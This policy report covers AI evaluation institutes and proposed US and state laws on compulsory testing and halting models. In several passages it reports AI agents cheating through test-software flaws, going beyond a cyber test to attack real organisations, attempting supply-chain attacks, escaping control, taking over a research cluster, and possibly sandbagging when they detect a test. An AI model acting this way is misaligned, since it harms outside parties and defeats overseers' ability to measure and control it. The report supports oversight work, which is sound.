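Cheating can inflate a capability score. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks but gets 10 of the answers through a flaw in the test software, it has demonstrated the intended skill only 50 times. Since models' own accounts of how they solved the tasks aren't reliable, testers have to read records of what the models did. The records can run to millions of words, and AISI has released a tool called Transect to help people follow them.

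In August AISI disclosed a more serious incident, in which agents took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they used it to go beyond their task. In October the institute published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install).

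AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It resumed most testing at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Zero Energy runs had no internet access, which protects outsiders but makes the test less like a real attack, in which the model could look things up.

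The institute also began to test for this behaviour deliberately. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The rate in ordinary use could be lower, because an agent might behave more recklessly if it can tell that it is in a simulation. However, the August incident shows that at least one model has behaved this way in ordinary use.

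### From test results to real risk

#### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is in a test could behave better than usual or hide an ability (sandbagging). Models can find clues that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment, where it identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of AISI's research history.

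In its 2025 report, AISI said it had seen models underperform when told to but had no evidence of any doing so spontaneously. This lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because a model that successfully hid an ability would look like one that lacked it. High scores are harder to fake. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network 12 times, which shows that it had the ability to do so unless it cheated. Evaluation awareness therefore casts most doubt on low capability scores and on good behaviour during tests.

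#### Time and budgets

Testers with a week's access can run only the tests they already have. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared seven days after the model's release and used a restricted set of tests because of how the model was hosted. Results can also change with later access, as they did with the second Mythos checkpoint.

A low token limit understates ability in the same way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the limit in AISI's time-horizon tests. At the same price per token, a run that used the full AISI limit would cost less than $6. AISI keeps the limit because without it the best models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. The published trend is therefore a fair comparison between models, but it understates what each can do for someone willing to pay more.

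#### Safeguards on or off

CAISI tested the capabilities of American models without the filters that developers run around them, but left the models' trained refusals in place. The same tests with all safeguards on would show what an ordinary user can get from the models. Neither result alone is enough to judge the risk, which also depends on how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

AISI separately measures the strength of a model's safeguards by how long its experts need to break them. One model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort to break as those of another model released six months earlier.

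For open-weight models the distinction matters less, because anyone who runs the model can remove its safeguards. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks on developing software attacks, so for some uses there was no need to remove them. One possible remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked on open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

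#### Tests that become too easy

The mathematics scores in CAISI's table are so close to 100% that they barely distinguish the models. AISI has the same problem with its hacking tasks. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon slightly more than doubles in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. An institute that waits until it needs a test to start building one will therefore usually be late, and it has to design the test for models well beyond the current best.

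#### Models that no institute sees

A trend line includes only the models that developers release or submit. Suppose time horizons double every 4.7 months and a company uses its best model internally for four months before any institute tests it. The company's staff would then be working with a model whose time horizon is about 1.8 times the highest on the institute's chart. If internal models were improving faster, the gap would be wider, and the institute would have no data to detect it.

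### Trends in test results and compute totals

Test results can reveal an improvement that barely affects a model's compute total. The second Mythos checkpoint, for example, was the same model after more training, so its recorded compute would have been at most somewhat higher. Tests can also measure abilities separately. They showed that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general capability, a difference that its training compute can't explain.

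A compute total is available earlier than evaluation scores, and a model can't lower it by deliberately underperforming. It also has no maximum, so it still shows a tenfold difference between models trained with 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP when every model scores 100% on an evaluation.

With both a model's training compute and its test results, officials could measure how quickly a compute threshold is becoming less useful. Suppose one model reaches an 80% horizon of four hours after training with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and six months later another reaches it with 3 × 10^25. The compute needed for that ability has fallen to a third in six months, and would fall to a ninth in a year at that rate. The EU's AI Office, which receives compute figures, could make this calculation once it has comparable test results.

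## Whether evaluators should have legal powers

AISI and CAISSI can test only the models that developers give them, so several American lawmakers want to make access compulsory. Some company leaders now support similar measures. In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed independent testing backed by government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). By early December, there were three federal proposals to create such a power, and California's governor had published a plan for a state version. None of these proposals is law.

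A government could give an evaluator the right to examine a model, demand documents about it, or stop its release. It can grant any of these rights without the others. Most arguments for voluntary testing are about access, while the power to block a release raises separate problems.

### The case for voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary access argue that it is faster, because nobody has to draft a formal demand or wait for lawyers to answer it. Events in 2026 mostly support this. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Four months after the EU AI Office gained the power to demand access, there were no reports that it had used it. But Anthropic wanted AISI to test Mythos, and voluntary access can only be this fast when the developer is willing.

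The effect of legal powers on trust and candour is harder to assess. Developers often give the institutes access to versions of their models without safeguards, and they discuss the faults that testers find. A company facing a legal demand might supply only what the law required. This is plausible, but no government is known to have forced a frontier developer to hand over an unreleased model, so there is no known case to compare with voluntary access.

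Voluntary disclosure also has gaps. The European Commission learned of some agent escapes from the press, and Wiblin complains that OpenAI still hasn't fully described an incident in which a swarm of agents took over one of its research clusters. Companies also don't always know about their own incidents, as Anthropic's late discovery of its own showed. Anthropic couldn't have reported incidents it didn't know about, though a legal duty to report might have made it look for them sooner.

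The last argument concerns trade secrets, because a company that fights a demand in court may have to explain how its model works, and court filings can become public. Judges can seal sensitive documents, so this risk seems manageable. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, poses a more serious difficulty in American law. Zvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who sees Fourth Amendment problems even in the auditor-access clause that Anthropic drafted. Voluntary access is legally safer in the United States, at least until a court has ruled on a compulsory scheme, because a developer's consent largely avoids the question.

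### The case for compulsory access

The usual argument for a statute is that developers can stop cooperating whenever they like. There is little evidence so far that they have done so, and the main threat to AISI's access in 2026 came from the US government.

Developers' control over timing is a better argument for legal powers. A statute could set a minimum period for testing, which CAISSI's published agreements don't, and could start that period when a company begins using a model internally. Starting then matters because the case for compulsion is strongest for unreleased models, such as one of the two behind the Hugging Face breach. CAISSI has no list of such models. Wiblin suggests that Congress ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under oath which models they are training and how much compute they are using. The repealed Biden order would have given officials much of that information routinely.

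Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argues that companies that take more care risk falling behind those that take less, which makes voluntary self-regulation "difficult to sustain", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Anthropic's Amodei, for example, said the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If cyber ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a competitor that didn't wait would gain about 23% in six weeks. A rule that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage among American companies, but not against foreign competitors.

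Evaluators can have compulsory powers and still rely mainly on cooperation. The EU AI Office talks to developers informally first and keeps its formal powers in reserve. On the evidence so far, a modest power to learn about internal models and test them would fill a gap, and developers who already cooperate would notice little change.

### A test that cannot stop a release

A right to test models may achieve little if developers can launch them anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which the US AI safety institute must evaluate every frontier model before release but can't block one. Developers may also launch after a set deadline even if the institute hasn't finished, so the strength of the requirement depends on the institute's capacity to evaluate models in time.

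Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, or 30 a year in total, and an evaluation takes one team four weeks. Two teams can complete 26 evaluations a year, so at least four models would reach the public without a finished evaluation. The number of unevaluated models would be higher if the developers launched several in the same month. Without the deadline, the shortage of evaluation teams would delay launches instead, and companies would have a reason to lobby for a bigger institute.

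### Three federal proposals

Hashim and colleagues report that the three main proposals would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ mainly in who does the testing and what happens if the results are unclear.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | Draft SAFE AI Act |
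|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Evaluator | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Stage | Continuing assessment, in the July version | Before release | Before internal use and before release |
| Power to block | Commerce Department, in an emergency | No release without government approval | Commerce secretary |
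| Coverage | Above 10^26 operations, in the July version | The most advanced models | Frontier models |
| Growth in capability | Disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement | No limit reported | Regulator can limit growth in capability or inputs |

#### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes its three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion for "very large" developers, and roughly five companies meet them. These companies must also hire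 an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* distinguishes the auditor, who certifies that a company follows its own framework, from the verifier, who judges whether the framework would reduce catastrophic risk if followed. If a company's framework required only one hacking test a year, the company would pass the audit by running that test, but the verifier could still reject the framework as inadequate.

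The efficient laboratory from the earlier comparison, with $200 million in revenue and $1.5 billion a year in research spending, would fall outside all three tiers because its model used 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would need an auditor but no verifier, however good the model was at hacking.

The July bill sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A 30-day violation could therefore cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation under the state laws. Large developers must also report catastrophic risks from internal use.

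Trahan then revised the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hasn't formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

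#### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would reverse the usual default by creating a licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. When evaluators are unsure about a model, the FRONTIER Act lets the developer sell it unless the government intervenes, whereas the MONITOR Act would keep it unreleased until the government was satisfied.

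Licensing therefore deals better with weak evidence of danger, but slow or timid officials do more harm under it. Hashim and colleagues describe approval as a requirement for release, so a company would not need it for a model used only by its own staff, unless other provisions of the bill covered internal use.

#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff used them and again before release. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. This liability rule might well have applied to the Hugging Face breach if it had been in force. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of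 the sponsors, describes the power to stop models as "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers.

The draft would also let the federal institute require developers to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Hashim and colleagues believe this power and a power to require human oversight could together amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

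Setting such a limit would be difficult. Suppose the institute ruled that a developer's cyber time horizon could at most double in six months. At AISI's estimated trend, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.4 in that time, so the limit would slow it somewhat. But AISI could no longer measure the horizon reliably once the best models solved all of its longest tasks. A limit on inputs such as compute is easier to check, but companies can offset it with better methods. For example, they could do so under California's proposed cap on compute for automated research.

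The draft would also delay most of its measures for 18 months, although the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. A law signed on 1 March 2027 would not fully apply until September 2028. If the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about fourteenfold over those 18 months. FRONTIER and MONITOR would also face delays, because verification organisations must exist and have qualified staff before they can assess anyone.

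#### Narrower bills

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems to be slowed or shut down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. At the earlier estimate of $140 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP today, and will buy more as computing gets cheaper. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this revenue requirement would exempt every newly released model, unless the law treated it as a version of an older system.

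The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have applied to that breach, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a lighter proposal, would direct the federal institute to track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides.

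### The court-ordered halt in Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill, which may use both compute and company finances to determine coverage, takes a narrower approach to blocking a model. An outside evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

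Baker Botts explains that the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model, according to CNA.

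Baker Botts notes that none of the recently disclosed incidents caused harm on that scale. A judge might still have ordered a halt, because the test concerns future risk. But the department would have needed to persuade the judge that a model known to have harmed only a few companies could soon cause a disaster.

Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, because the June export controls had halted its most advanced models without court approval. Bullock accepts that Congress might sensibly limit emergency powers if it didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. He also credits the draft with giving auditors better access than the July FRONTIER Act does, and with employing them on a continuing basis. But he considers the draft weaker overall because it gives officials almost no authority to write rules.

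*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. This criticism seems right, since the draft would remove powers that other agencies may already have. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

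Amodei's proposals of 30 November are much stronger. They include embedded evaluators, risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to build its successor. Bullock liked the essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it, because the October draft was the only federal bill the company had promoted.

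Requiring a judge's approval for a halt protects companies against political abuse, but a court hearing takes time, and a model that has escaped its developer's control can do damage in hours. Congress could let the Commerce secretary order a halt for a few days and require a judge's approval to extend it. The government could then act quickly, and a company targeted for political reasons would soon get a hearing.

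### The prospects in Congress

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Passage is more likely in the next Congress, in which Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate.

Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. President Trump opposes binding rules, so Wiblin expects strong legislation to fail unless something changes Trump's mind or shocks Congress. He thinks funding for CAISI has a better chance, because Congress could put it in a budget or defence bill that the president would find hard to veto.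 That would increase the institute's capacity without giving it new powers.

### State audits and verifiers

States can't direct CAISSI, and few could build a laboratory like AISI. They have therefore turned to private evaluators.

California's legislators first tried a voluntary scheme. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers that chose to seek certification would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That defence could attract developers, but it would also give them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, another 2025 bill, provided for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints of misconduct.

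The California governor's November 2026 plan would go much further. It would have state-licensed verifiers provide continuing oversight and would create an emergency power to shut down dangerous models. The legislature would have to pass a law first. Wiblin wants California to act as a stopgap until Congress does, and the state is well placed to do so because several leading developers have their headquarters there. A shutdown order works best on a model that its developer hosts, so for open-weight models the state would have to act before release.

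Illinois has gone furthest in enacted law, requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Its auditors, like those in the FRONTIER Act, check compliance, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Annual audits can also miss a model entirely if the developer releases and replaces it between audits. New York's oversight office registers large developers, but the law has no general requirement that they submit models for testing. Tam, in *United States*, describes a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

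Federal legislation could still displace these schemes. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on third-party audits, while Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. Courts might have trouble deciding which laws are weaker, because a state law could be stronger for some companies and weaker for others. Illinois, for example, requires audits of companies that would be too small to need a federal verifier, but a federal verifier would examine the largest companies more thoroughly than an Illinois auditor.

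### Objections to compulsory evaluation

#### Companies could capture their evaluators

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That would rule out an obvious bribe, but an evaluator hoping for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. A verification organisation would have only about five very large developers as customers, so it could lose a fifth of its business if one left. A regulator could reduce the problem by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the evaluators itself.

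Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object that nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers reliably, so companies could get an official "stamp of approval" and carry on dangerously. This is a good reason not to present a licence as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to do without evaluations, since AISI has repeatedly found dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in its tests. Even an unreliable test can justify stopping a model that fails it.

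#### There are too few qualified people

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Separate evaluators for the federal government, California and Illinois would compete for the few who remain.

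The Foundation for American Innovation favours private verifiers because it expects them to have more expertise and capacity than the government. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that, with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than an industry of assessors that would have to be built from scratch. The small number of developers supports government-run assessment for now. AISI has shown that about 100 people can test the leading models, and a country would need only one such team. Private firms would be more useful for routine audits of many medium-sized companies.

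#### Politicians could misuse a government tester

The most serious objection to the SAFE AI Act in its present form is that a future cabinet secretary could use evaluators inside companies to punish unfriendly firms or go easy on favoured ones. The evaluators would work for the government, and the secretary could block a model. CAISSI has no permanent director and reportedly answers to the White House, and the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

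Private verifiers don't remove politics from testing, because the government licenses them and may decide what they look for. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains that under the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, the US institute would set the acceptable level of risk together with the White House science office and national security agencies. A fixed term for the institute's director, published criteria and quick review by a judge would protect testing from politics better than moving it to private firms.

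#### The results could stay secret

A statute could make the June order's secret tests compulsory and still keep them secret, because a right to test doesn't give the public a right to know the results. The July FRONTIER Act lets developers redact their transparency reports to protect trade secrets and security, but it also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports. Sending the results to several offices, including some led by the president's opponents, makes it harder for one administration to hide them.

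#### The cost could keep out smaller companies

Compliance costs fall more heavily on small companies. A $2 million annual audit would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $50 million, but only 0.02% for one earning $10 billion. The FRONTIER Act, however, requires audits only from developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Three such audits would cost them at most 0.6% of that spending.

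A long wait for approval could hurt a small developer more than the fee. A large company can sell its existing models while it waits, but a start-up may have only one. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, a regulator with too few evaluators could unintentionally favour the biggest companies. Exempting small companies would avoid this, but an efficient small laboratory could then release a dangerous model without approval. Regulators could instead give small developers a short, free initial test and fully evaluate only the models that do well on dangerous tasks. This would cost less than fully evaluating every model and miss fewer dangerous models than an exemption.
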